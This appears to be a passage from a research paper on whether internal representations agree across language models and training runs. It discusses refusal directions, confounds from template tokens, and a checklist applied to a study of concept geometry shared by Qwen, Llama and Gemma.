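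These correlations come from one choice of layer and token. At a later layer and the last template token, pairs of runs on the same data had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82. The range of 0.42 to 0.67 also comes from one type of prompt, harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak attempt. On these prompts, the average correlation was 0.40 lower between runs than within a run, but it was only 0.15 lower on plain harmful requests and 0.18 lower on benign ones. Larger models may also agree more closely than these small ones. The ceiling therefore has to come from the same prompts and the same measure as the comparison it is used for.

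If models from two companies agree about as well as two runs of one model, the differences in the companies' data and methods have had little measurable effect. If the two companies' models agree much better than that, the prompts are a likely cause. The harm scores that depended on each request's final token (Section 5) agreed far more closely between runs than the refusal scores did. Using the agreement between two runs as a ceiling cannot reveal such a confound on its own, because both runs share it.

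Chang and colleagues also fitted rotations between runs, using activations for 512 instructions at every token position except the first. About half of the activations came from template tokens. For target models from one of the runs, the rotated refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with one of the target's own refusal directions. When they left the template tokens out of the fit, the similarity was 0.12 to 0.30.

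The template tokens may have made the match look better than it was. Alternatively, the second rotation may have failed because it was fitted without the template tokens, which the refusal directions came from. The coverage score of Armstrong and colleagues could help decide between these explanations, since coverage should be low without the template tokens if the second is right. Until someone checks this, a cosine of 0.95 or 0.2 from such a map is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens were used to fit it.

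### A checklist, applied to Feature Stories

The questions below cover the main ways a claim of agreement between models can go wrong. The right-hand column applies them to Scherbakov and colleagues' claim that Qwen, Llama and Gemma share a geometry of 1,036 concepts.

| Question about the claim | Feature Stories |
|---|---|
| Do the two sets of texts differ only in the concept? | Each pair of stories shares its set-up, language, genre and writer, but word counts still separate the two sides at 0.986. |
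| Does a second sample of texts give the same direction? | Yes. Directions from separate halves have a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995. |
| Did the choice of layer favour agreement? | Probably not. The models agree strongly at matched depths throughout the middle third of their layers. |
| Do shuffled labels or an unrelated contrast on the same texts agree less? | The comparison between models does not include this null. |
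| Do word counts or an untrained network give the same pattern? | The word masking covers ten vectors in Qwen, not the geometry shared by the three models. |
| Do the models still agree when each receives a different dataset? | All three received the same stories. Within one model, changing the writer gives a cosine of about 0.87. |
| How well do two training runs of one model agree? | The study has no repeated training runs. |
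| Does the direction have the same effect in each model? | The vectors steer all three models towards their concepts, but the words they promote mostly differ. |

The sampling and the choice of layers are sound, so noise and selection do not explain the agreement. The evidence supports the claim that the three models arrange these stories in nearly the same way, but it does not yet show how much of that arrangement comes from the concepts and how much from the stories' vocabulary.

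Researchers could run a much better test on the existing data by computing Llama's vectors from stories by one of the two writing models and Gemma's from stories by the other, then comparing the two tables of cosines. If the median correlation stayed near 0.987, the habits of a single writer could not explain it. But both writers worked from the same one-sentence descriptions and probably used many of the same words for an apology or a betrayal, so researchers would still need the word table to find out how much those shared words matter.
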